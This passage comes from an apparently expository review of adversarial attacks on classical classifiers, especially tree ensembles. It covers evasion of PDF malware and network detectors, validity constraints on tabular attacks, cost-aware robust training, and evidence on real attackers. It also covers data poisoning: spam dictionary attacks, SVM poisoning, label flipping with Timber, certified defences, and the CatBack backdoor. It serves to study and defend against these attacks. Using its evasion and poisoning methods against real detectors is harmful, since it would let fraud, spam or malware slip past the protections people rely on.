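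Impossible inputs can invalidate the upper bound on robust accuracy without affecting the lower bound. A certificate that covers every change within a budget also covers the valid ones, so the lower bound holds as long as the budget includes everything a real attacker can do. But an impossible evading vector does not prove that a valid one exists, so robust accuracy against real attackers may be higher than the supposed upper bound.

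### Working files that evade PDF detectors

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov tested attacks on PDFrate, a random forest that classifies PDF files by their metadata and structure. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker knows everything about the classifier. Šrndić and Laskov argued that this is rarely true of a system deployed online, although an attacker can learn a lot about it from other sources. They therefore defined several more realistic scenarios and adapted known attacks to them.

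Even simple attacks substantially lowered PDFrate's scores and detection accuracy. PDFrate's original defence worked only when the attack exactly matched the one its designers had anticipated. Dalvi and colleagues' adversary-aware spam filter would have the same weakness against a spammer who adds more words than necessary.

A second study avoided the problem of impossible vectors by changing the files themselves. Its method, described in *Poster: Automatically Evading Classifiers*, is a random search for variants of a malicious file that stay malicious but that the detector accepts. The study attacked two detectors, PDFrate and Hidost. Hidost is a support vector machine that uses the structural paths inside a PDF as features. In the full study, published in 2016, the search found an evading variant of all 500 malicious files for each detector.

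A success rate of 100% on both detectors shows that neither was safe, but not which was easier to evade. The search also needs the detector to classify many variants and a way to check that each variant still works. An attacker who cannot query the detector would have to use a substitute.

The votes inside a random forest can reveal some of these attacks. In tests on PDFrate, most errors, including those caused by evasion, had a different pattern of votes from correct decisions. The detector can therefore label such files uncertain rather than malicious or benign, although a small share of other files also gets that label. This works best when each tree uses only a random subset of the features, because an attack that fools some trees is less likely to fool the rest. An attacker who knows about the defence could look for variants on which the trees agree.

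### Which success rates survive validity checks?

Attackers can easily add content to a PDF file without breaking it. Tables often have stricter rules, yet reported success rates can be almost as high. *Boundary on the Table* reports that, across five datasets, its attack made XGBoost, CatBoost (another boosting program) and random forests give a wrong label chosen by the attacker in 95.8% to 100% of cases. The attack could take at most ten steps per row.

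The method adjusts every altered row so that its values stay within permitted ranges and are whole numbers or existing categories where required. But the results tables list only accuracy, success rates and numbers of steps, not how large the changes were or how many altered rows passed an independent check. Larger steps may also produce unrealistic changes, according to the discussion of step sizes.

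A more basic problem is that on two of the five datasets, the attack can change the correct answer. Balance-Scale lists the weights on the two arms of a scale and their distances from the centre, and the classifier predicts which side goes down. With a weight of 2 at distance 3 on the left and a weight of 5 at distance 1 on the right, the scale tips left, since 6 is more than 5. If the attack moves the right-hand weight to distance 2, the scale tips right, and a classifier that changes its prediction from left to right is correct. TicTacToe has the same problem, because changing a square can change who has won. The attack's success rate was 100% on both datasets, but some of these successes may not be classifier errors. The results on credit-card approval, around 96% for all three ensembles, are more relevant, but their practical meaning depends on which fields the attack changed.

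*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks with and without validity rules. The target was a CatBoost model that detects hostile network traffic from four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol, and the state of the connection. Protocol and state are categories, so the model receives each as a group of columns, exactly one of which should be 1 and the others 0. The table shows how many of the model's decisions each attack changed on 1,000 records. Boundary Attack, like HopSkipJump, needs only predicted labels. A2PM is designed for tabular data and uses information about the distribution of valid data.

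| Attack | No validity rules | With validity rules |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% |
| A2PM | Not tested | 89.2% |

With no rules limiting its changes, HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 into columns that should hold only 0 or 1. For the second column of the table, Silva and colleagues repaired the results of HopSkipJump, Boundary Attack and ZOO by rounding whole-number features and keeping only the largest value in each category. This repair eliminated about half of HopSkipJump's successes and most of Boundary Attack's.

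Silva and colleagues also report that HopSkipJump's success rate without rules falls from 81.8% to 0.12% after an adjustment for realism. The adjustment multiplies the success rate by a factor that shrinks as the typical distance from the original grows, so 0.12% is not the share of altered records that were valid. The typical distance was 147, compared with a plausibility limit of about 4, which gives a factor of 0.0014. The repaired rate of 42.9% is a better estimate of how much of the attack survives simple rules. It may still understate what a determined attacker could achieve, because the repair took place only after the search had finished.

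A2PM, which followed rules throughout, changed the most decisions and took 0.17 seconds for all 1,000 records. In a separate test, it made the model label 84.5% of the hostile records as harmless. Strict rules on the format of the data therefore did not protect this model. Evaluating it with invalid attacks would have made it look safer. Silva and colleagues combine their measures into a robustness score from 0 to 100, and in the worst case the model scored 73 with the invalid attacks but only 13 with the valid ones. The score was higher with the invalid attacks because it discounts unrealistic successes, and almost all of their successes were unrealistic.

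The 89.2% success rate is for well-formed records, which are not necessarily working network attacks. The plausibility limit allowed both the protocol and the connection state to change, but an intruder may be unable to switch protocols without abandoning the attack. Silva and colleagues leave most rules about dependencies between features to future work. Their model also had only four features, two of them categorical, so the result may not apply to detectors with dozens of features.

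The high success rates of Square Attack, the random search that was so effective against XGBoost, have a similar limitation. Rajhans and Khawarev did not enforce validity in any of their attacks, and they acknowledge that some altered records match no real traffic, because the number of packets restricts the number of bytes. They consider unrestricted changes more reasonable for phishing, since the attacker builds the page. However, they describe the phishing features as having only two or three possible values. A yes-or-no feature coded as 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so their largest budget, 0.3 standard deviations, allows a change of at most 0.15, while a valid change would have to be 1.

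Some newer attacks take dependencies between features into account. One is CaFA, the attack with a repair step that Yadav and colleagues used. Researchers can compare its success before and after repair, but a learned rule that holds only by chance in the data could exclude a valid attack. Silva and colleagues list TabularBench among the existing tools for tabular data, but complain that most such tools produce attacks without comparing them systematically.

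The exact program for tree ensembles can already require each categorical feature to have exactly one active value. Adding a continuous variable for each feature value, linked to the yes-or-no threshold variables, would make it possible to write "total income equals salary plus other income" as another linear constraint.

### Adding costs

Rules separate possible changes from impossible ones, but some possible changes are too expensive to be worth making. *Boundary on the Table* credits Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) with threat models that include both the attacker's costs and their gain, or utility. It gives the general problem as

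minimise c(δ) − U(f(x + δ), y), with δ among the permitted changes

where c(δ) is the cost of the change and U is the value of the resulting decision to the attacker. Suppose a fraudster can evade a detector by buying access to an old account for 60 euros. This is not worthwhile for a stolen payment of 50 euros, but it is for one of 820 euros. A threat model with one fixed budget treats both payments alike. If the budget depends on the gain, the defender needs the most robustness for large payments.

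Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, train trees to account for how hard or expensive each feature is for an attacker to change. This is not the team behind the four-case split criterion. They point out that the same feature may be easy to change in one direction and hard in the other. For example, malware authors can easily remove a digital signature from a program but cannot easily add one from Microsoft. Registering a new domain name also costs less than renting a new server.

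An expert first sorts each increase and each decrease into one of four cost categories, from negligible to high. The cheaper the change, the further the attacker may move the feature. Feature j, with value xⱼ, can then take any value in the interval

[xⱼ − lⱼ, xⱼ + hⱼ]

where lⱼ and hⱼ are the separate limits for decreases and increases. The limits can also depend on the example, so that legitimate users, who have no reason to evade the classifier, do not move at all.

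This can preserve accuracy that symmetric limits would lose. In the earlier example with six payments, an attacker who could move every payment by 0.1 forced the threshold down from 0.50 to 0.34, and the tree misclassified one legitimate payment. If only fraudsters alter their payments, and they can lower the feature by at most 0.01, the closest fraudulent payment, at 0.52, cannot get below 0.51. The threshold can then stay at 0.50, where the tree classifies all six payments correctly even under attack.

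To score a split, the training program assigns the examples that could cross the threshold, one at a time, to whichever side makes the split worse. This greedy method does not always find the worst case, but it does for the eight payments on which the four-case criterion failed. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the greedy method found a worse case than the four-case criterion did for 88% to almost 100% of the splits, depending on the dataset.

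The first test of the method set equal limits on all features. On average, evading its boosted trees required changes 1.25 times as large as evading those trained with the four-case criterion, and for random forests the changes were 1.7 times as large. The biggest gain for forests, on the IJCNN dataset, is misleading because that forest rarely predicted the less common class. It was 92% accurate, but 90% of the examples belonged to the other class, and its area under the ROC curve was only 0.75.

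Chen and colleagues tested training with costs mainly on a detector of spam links on Twitter, trained on almost 296,000 examples. Its features describe the chain of redirections behind a link, the servers in that chain and the account that posted the link. They assumed, for example, that spammers can add countries to a chain at negligible cost but cannot easily remove them, because spammers depend on servers in many places. They trained 19 models with different limits and used the exact program to find the lowest total cost of evading each one. Evading the best model cost 10.6 times as much as evading an ordinary model. Training with costs could also give higher accuracy and fewer false alarms than the four-case criterion with equal limits. Allowing larger changes during training usually reduced accuracy but did not always make the model more robust.

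The figure of 10.6 depends on the experts' judgement. Chen and colleagues set the cost per unit of change in inverse proportion to the limits used in training, so the test assumes that the experts ranked the costs correctly. If spammers find a cheap way to make a change that the experts considered expensive, the real increase in cost could be much smaller. The intervals also treat features as independent, although one new server may change several of them.

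### What real attackers do

The practical importance of these attacks depends on how criminals try to evade classifiers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined a deep-learning phishing detector in use at a security company. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. A small sample of the rest contained tricks that had been known for decades.

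This evidence does not rule out more sophisticated attacks. The detector had flagged all 9,000 pages as uncertain, so they would not include a page that it accepted with high confidence. A public database also misses attacks that nobody noticed or reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove their claim.

Apruzzese and colleagues also give reasons why laboratory attacks may be hard to carry out. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers are meant to stop attacks that rely on many queries. Facebook does not respond immediately, so spammers cannot easily learn from its response. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners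 submitted last and the third-placed team first, which suggests that query counts leave out much of the human effort. Yet only three of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four security conferences from 2019 to 2021 gave a cost in dollars.

Other researchers have made the same argument about network intrusion detection. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier assessments ignored how models change over time. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders have neither the model's gradients nor an easy way to query it, and that the features constrain one another. It considers the most practical attack to be simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

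Attacks on tree ensembles do not need gradients, so the absence of gradients is a weak argument that trees are safe. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues, in reply to Apruzzese and colleagues, that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best. Square Attack works in much the same way. Query limits are therefore a more relevant obstacle, and they vary between systems. For example, a spammer can test messages on a shared mail filter, while an intruder may get no feedback from a company's internal monitoring.

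There is some evidence of attacks in practice. Interviews in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) revealed semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems in use. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concludes that such incidents are less common than ordinary security incidents. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that they are much more frequent than many practitioners realise. Both claims can be true, since attacks on machine learning can be rarer than ordinary security incidents and still more common than many practitioners think.

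Publicly documented attacks by criminals on a deployed tree ensemble are hard to find. The closest case is PDFrate, which real intrusion detection systems have used, but researchers carried out the attacks on it described above. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a successful evasion may go unnoticed and victims may never disclose what kind of model failed.

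## What can an attacker do by corrupting the training data?

Attackers can rarely edit a company's existing training data, but they can often add to it. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) gives the example of malware detectors, whose developers collect samples from public repositories and honeypots (machines set up to attract attacks). Malware authors can plant files in both. A spam filter that keeps learning from incoming mail is even easier to reach, because anyone can send it a message.

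### Ordinary words that become suspicious

In Nelson and colleagues' 2008 attack on SpamBayes, the attacker sends spam that contains tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter trains on these messages, correctly labeled as spam, and learns to treat the words as more typical of spam, so legitimate mail that contains them looks like spam too. If this happens often enough, the user may turn the filter off and see all the spam. A company bidding for a contract could also use this method to stop rival bids from reaching the customer.

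SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Before an adjustment for words it has rarely seen, the score is

score = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 messages of each kind, and then trains on 100 attack messages that contain both words in this invented example.

| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam messages with it | Score before | Score after |
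|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Rare | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

The common word and the rare word start out equally typical of legitimate mail. The attack hardly affects the common word but turns the rare one into a strong sign of spam. It therefore has the most effect on names and places specific to one person's mail, such as "Berkshire" and "Marriott", which had got spam past Graham-Cumming's filter.

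Nelson and colleagues show that adding a word to the attack message never lowers the expected spam score of the next legitimate message. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim should therefore include every possible word. They approximated this attack with an English dictionary of 98,568 words and with the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. When messages containing that list made up 1% of 10,000 training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack messages were so long that, at 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined.

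An attacker who wants to block one message can send much shorter spam, containing only words that the message is likely to include. To block a rival's bid, for example, the spam might contain the names of the rival's products and employees. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 target messages and an inbox of 5,000. With 300 attack messages, guessing 30% of a target's words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32%.

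The defence Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) measures how each new training message affects a spam filter's accuracy. For each of five random samples, it trains a filter on 20 messages, with and without the new one, and tests both versions on 50 others. Adding a dictionary-attack message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while adding an ordinary spam message made it misjudge at most 4.4 more. A threshold between these values caught every dictionary-attack message without rejecting any ordinary spam. An attacker could try to stay below the threshold by spreading the dictionary words over more messages. RONI fails against the targeted attack, because that attack makes the filter misjudge a message that has not arrived yet.

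A second defence recalculated the thresholds for "spam" and "unsure" from mail held back from training. Legitimate mail no longer landed in the spam folder, but the filter marked almost all spam as unsure even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training mail.

### One image among a hundred

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov worked out where to place a single injected example so that it does the most damage to a support vector machine. The attacker fixes the example's label and collects a separate validation set of similar data. The attacker then looks for the features x_c that maximise the hinge loss on the validation set:

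maximise over x_c: L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ g(xₖ))

The injected example affects this sum only through g, the score of a machine trained on the original data plus x_c. Finding the best x_c by trial and error would mean retraining the machine for each position tried.

The optimality conditions of support vector machine training let an attacker calculate the effect of moving x_c slightly without retraining the classifier. Of the training examples with non-zero weight αᵢ, those that are misclassified or too close to the boundary have the maximum weight, C. The others lie on the margin, with a score of exactly +1 or −1. If x_c moves slightly, the examples on the margin would still need to have these scores after retraining, and this requirement determines how the classifier changes.

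Take an invented case with one feature, a legitimate training example at 0 and a fraudulent one at 10. The boundary is at 5. The attacker injects an example at position c, between the two, and labels it legitimate. The examples on the margin are now those at c and 10, so the score wx + b must satisfy

10w + b = 1 and cw + b = −1

This gives w = 2/(10 − c) and puts the boundary halfway between c and 10. The table shows what happens to a fraudulent validation example at 8.

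| Injected example at | Boundary | Score at 8 | Loss at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 7 | +0.33 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 8.5 | −0.33 | 1.33 |

The loss is 4/(10 − c), so its slope is 4/(10 − c)², which the attacker can calculate without retraining. The slope is positive, so moving c to the right increases the damage. These equations don't apply to an example injected below 0, which would have no weight and no effect. With C = 1, different equations would also be needed above about 8.6, because the example would need more than the maximum weight.

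With many features, the same conditions become a system of linear equations. Solving it shows how the weights αᵢ and the constant b respond to a small move of x_c, which gives the attacker the gradient of L. The attacker starts with a copy of a real example and changes its label. The attacker then moves the copy uphill along the gradient in small steps, updating the trained machine after each one.

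Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on linear support vector machines, each trained on 100 images to tell two digits apart. In the runs they show, one injected image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Changing the label alone did much less harm. As the attack proceeded, the injected images came to resemble the digit on their false label. For example, the lower stroke of a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened.

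Injecting more images did more damage, though results varied widely between runs. One image was 1% of the training set, so the experiments do not show what a single image could do among thousands. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the training data and controls the label. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that a spammer often lacks this control, because recipients decide what counts as spam.

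### Changing only the labels

A label-flipping attack changes the labels of some training examples but not their features. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) gives the example of a spammer who opens a mailbox and reports spam as legitimate to mislead a filter that learns from users' reports.

Flipping labels at random is a weak attack. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (Bhargava and Stamp, 2025) tested it on classifiers that sort 8,054 malware samples into seven families. The support vector machine's accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels in each family were wrong. The random forest's accuracy fell almost linearly over the same range.

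The number of families probably explains part of the support vector machine's resistance. If 60% of a family's labels are wrong and spread evenly over the other six families, the correct label is still the most common, at 40% against 10% for each wrong one. With two classes, flipping half the labels at random would remove all information about the correct class.

An attacker can do more damage with fewer flipped labels by choosing which ones to flip. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) uses training gradients to make this choice, and reports that flipping 5% of the labels can reduce accuracy or make training unstable. Researchers have studied attacks on support vector machines in which the attacker chooses the labels to flip since 2011.

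Calzavara and colleagues divide the defences into two types. Sanitisation looks for suspicious examples before training, for instance by comparing each label with those of similar examples. Robust training limits the influence of bad examples, for instance through regularisation or by combining classifiers trained on small subsets of the data.

### How two labels can change a whole tree

A tree-learning program chooses the root split first, then chooses every later split within the groups that the root creates. An attacker who changes the root therefore changes the data the program uses to learn the rest of the tree. An invented set of 20 card payments shows how few labels an attacker may need to change to do this.

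| Kind of payment | Number | True label | Label after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, new account | 8 | Fraudulent | Fraudulent |
| Large, old account | 2 | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
| Small, new account | 1 | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| Small, old account | 9 | Legitimate | Legitimate |

Suppose the program measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity times its size. For a group with F fraudulent and L legitimate payments, this is 2FL/(F + L). The program adds the values for the two sides of each possible split and picks the one with the lowest total.

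| Labels | Split on amount | Split on account age |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 5.1 |
| One flipped | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Both flipped | 3.2 | 1.8 |

With the true labels, the payment amount separates the classes perfectly. After the attacker flips two labels, account age becomes the better root split. A tree with only this split would accept large payments from old accounts, as the attacker wanted. It would also flag small payments from new accounts, although the attacker changed none of their labels.

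Finding the best labels to flip in a real dataset is hard because there are about 10²³ ways to choose ten labels out of 1,000. A greedy attacker flips one label at a time, each time picking the one that reduces the tree's accuracy most. But even this requires training a new tree for every candidate in every round, or about 2.5 million trees for 500 flips in a dataset of 5,000.

Timber, an attack by Calzavara and colleagues, speeds up the greedy search by retraining only part of the tree. A split's score depends only on class counts, so with two classes a single label flip can affect it in only four ways. Timber uses this to mark the examples whose labels could be flipped without changing the best split at a node. In the table above, that is true of all 20 payments at the root, because no single flip makes account age the better split. For each candidate flip, Timber follows the example down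 the tree to the first node where the flip would change the split, and retrains from there. It gets the same result as the ordinary greedy attack. On Musk2, the largest of the four datasets tested, Timber took 1 hour 41 minutes, while the ordinary attack had not finished after ten hours.

The extension to random forests applies the same method to every tree and measures the loss of accuracy for the whole forest. Calzavara and colleagues tested it on forests of up to 15 trees, with flips equal to 10% of the training set, all in one class. They measured damage with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive examples detected. A perfect classifier scores 1.

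| Dataset | No attack | After Timber | With relabelling | With subset voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The relabelling defence gives each example the label its nearest neighbours share, if enough of them agree. Subset voting trains separate forests on small subsets of the data and takes a majority vote. Both defences helped on every dataset, but only the breast-cancer forests recovered almost fully. That dataset is easy to classify, since a single stump trained on clean data reaches an F1 score of 0.95.

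A variant of Timber that accepts the first harmful flip it finds was faster and did even more damage on Musk2, reducing the F1 score to 0.34. The best attack that ignored how the forest learns reduced it to 0.49. Timber assumes the attacker knows the training data and the forest's settings. But it chose its flips against the undefended forest, so an attacker who took the defence into account might do more damage than the last two columns show.

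### Proofs that cover every poisoned dataset

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) certifies predictions against an attacker who has added up to n examples to the training set, when the defender does not know which ones. A prediction is safe if removing any set of up to n training examples would leave it unchanged.

Their program, Antidote, uses abstract interpretation, as some certificates against evasion do. It runs the learning algorithm once on a representation of all the possible datasets, replacing exact counts with intervals. Drews and colleagues give an example with 13 training points and a single feature. The points at 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are white, and those at 0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are black. The best split is at 10, which puts seven white and two black points on the left.

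If the attacker may have added up to two of the points, there are 92 possible original datasets. The split at 10 remains one of the best in all of them. The share of white points on the left ranges from 5/7, if the attacker added two of the white ones, to 1, if the attacker added both black ones. White is always the majority, so the tree classifies an input of 5 as white.

When several splits could be the best, Antidote has to allow for all of them. It can merge the resulting datasets into one approximate description, which is fast but imprecise, or keep them separate, which takes more time and memory. On black-and-white images of 1s and 7s, with trees of depth 3 and up to 64 added images, the merged version certified 15 of 100 test digits at an average of 0.7 seconds per digit, while the separate version certified 52 at an average of 32 seconds.

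On the original greyscale images, Drews and colleagues certified the predictions of depth-2 trees for 38 of 100 test digits against 64 added images, about 0.5% of the 13,007 in the training set. For some digits, the certificate held for up to 192 added images.

Removing the attacker's examples does not undo an attack that changes the labels of legitimate examples. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extends Antidote to flipped labels, missing examples and combinations of these with added examples. The paper focuses mainly on biased data, such as records in which managers have wrongly given women poor evaluations, so its program can also restrict the changes to one group. The next table shows the percentage of test predictions certified when any labels, up to a given share of the training set, could be wrong.

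| Dataset | Training examples | 0.1% flipped | 0.2% flipped | 0.4% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 |
| Adult Income | 32,561 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 |

A share of 0.2% is about 65 labels on Adult Income, nine on COMPAS and two or three on Drug Consumption. The trees had one or two levels. COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, gave the lowest rates, probably because its best split separates the classes least cleanly.

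Certification rates also differed between demographic groups. With 0.4% of COMPAS labels flipped, Meyer and colleagues certified the predictions for about half of white women and for no Black people. When they changed the data at random and retrained the tree, more predictions changed for Black people than for white people, so the gap is unlikely to come only from imprecision in the certificates. A certified prediction can still be wrong, since the proof shows only that the poisoning did not affect it.

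### Votes from separate parts of the data

Both versions of Antidote certify only single trees. A defender who can change the training method can get a certificate for any kind of classifier by dividing the training examples into separate groups, training one classifier on each group, and taking a majority vote. A hash of each example's features decides its group, so an attacker who adds an example or changes a label affects only one group and can change at most one vote.

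Suppose 101 classifiers vote 80 to 21. Even if 29 poisoned examples each turned a vote, the result would be 51 to 50 and the prediction would not change. In general, the prediction is safe if there are fewer poisoned examples than half the winning margin. An ordinary random forest gives no such guarantee. When each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement, the sample contains about 63% of the training examples, so a single poisoned example can affect most of the trees.

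However, each classifier learns from very little data. To tolerate a given number of poisoned examples, the defender needs more than twice that many groups, even if the vote is unanimous. Withstanding 1% poisoned data therefore leaves fewer than 50 examples per group, whatever the size of the dataset. Withstanding 10%, as in the Timber experiments, leaves fewer than five.

The subset voting in those experiments was a variant of this method with 5 to 40 groups, each containing 2.5% to 20% of the data. With 40 groups of 20%, each example appears in eight groups on average, so one flipped label can change several votes. With 40 groups that share no examples, even a unanimous vote would be certified against only 19 poisoned examples. The improvements in the table are therefore measured results against one attack, and no certificate covers an attack of that size.

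### Boosted trees

Timber does not extend easily to boosted trees. Flipping a label usually leaves most of each tree in a forest intact, but in boosting it changes the errors of the early trees and therefore what every later tree has to correct. Retraining a small part of the model is then no longer enough.

Boosting is also known to be vulnerable to wrong labels, because later trees keep fitting the mislabelled examples. Bhargava and Stamp therefore expected boosted models to suffer from random flips. XGBoost and LightGBM lost accuracy quickly, though XGBoost lost slightly less than the random forest. But a standard gradient boosting machine was about as resistant as their fully connected network, the best model in the comparison. All three boosting programs use the same basic method, so the difference may come from settings such as tree depth.

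*CatBack* (2025) describes a backdoor attack on tabular data. The attacker plants training rows that contain a trigger (a particular pattern of feature values) and a label of the attacker's choice. The trained model then predicts that label for any new row containing the trigger, but works normally on other rows. In most cases, the attack was at least as effective against XGBoost as against neural networks such as TabNet. The results on one dataset suggest that the attack succeeded about 99% of the time with apparently 1% of the training data poisoned, while accuracy on ordinary rows was still around 85%. A defender who checks only accuracy on ordinary rows could easily miss such an attack.

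Other work on poisoning boosted trees since the start of 2025 is hard to find, especially from 2026. Voting over separate groups can also certify boosted ensembles, but again each ensemble has less training data.
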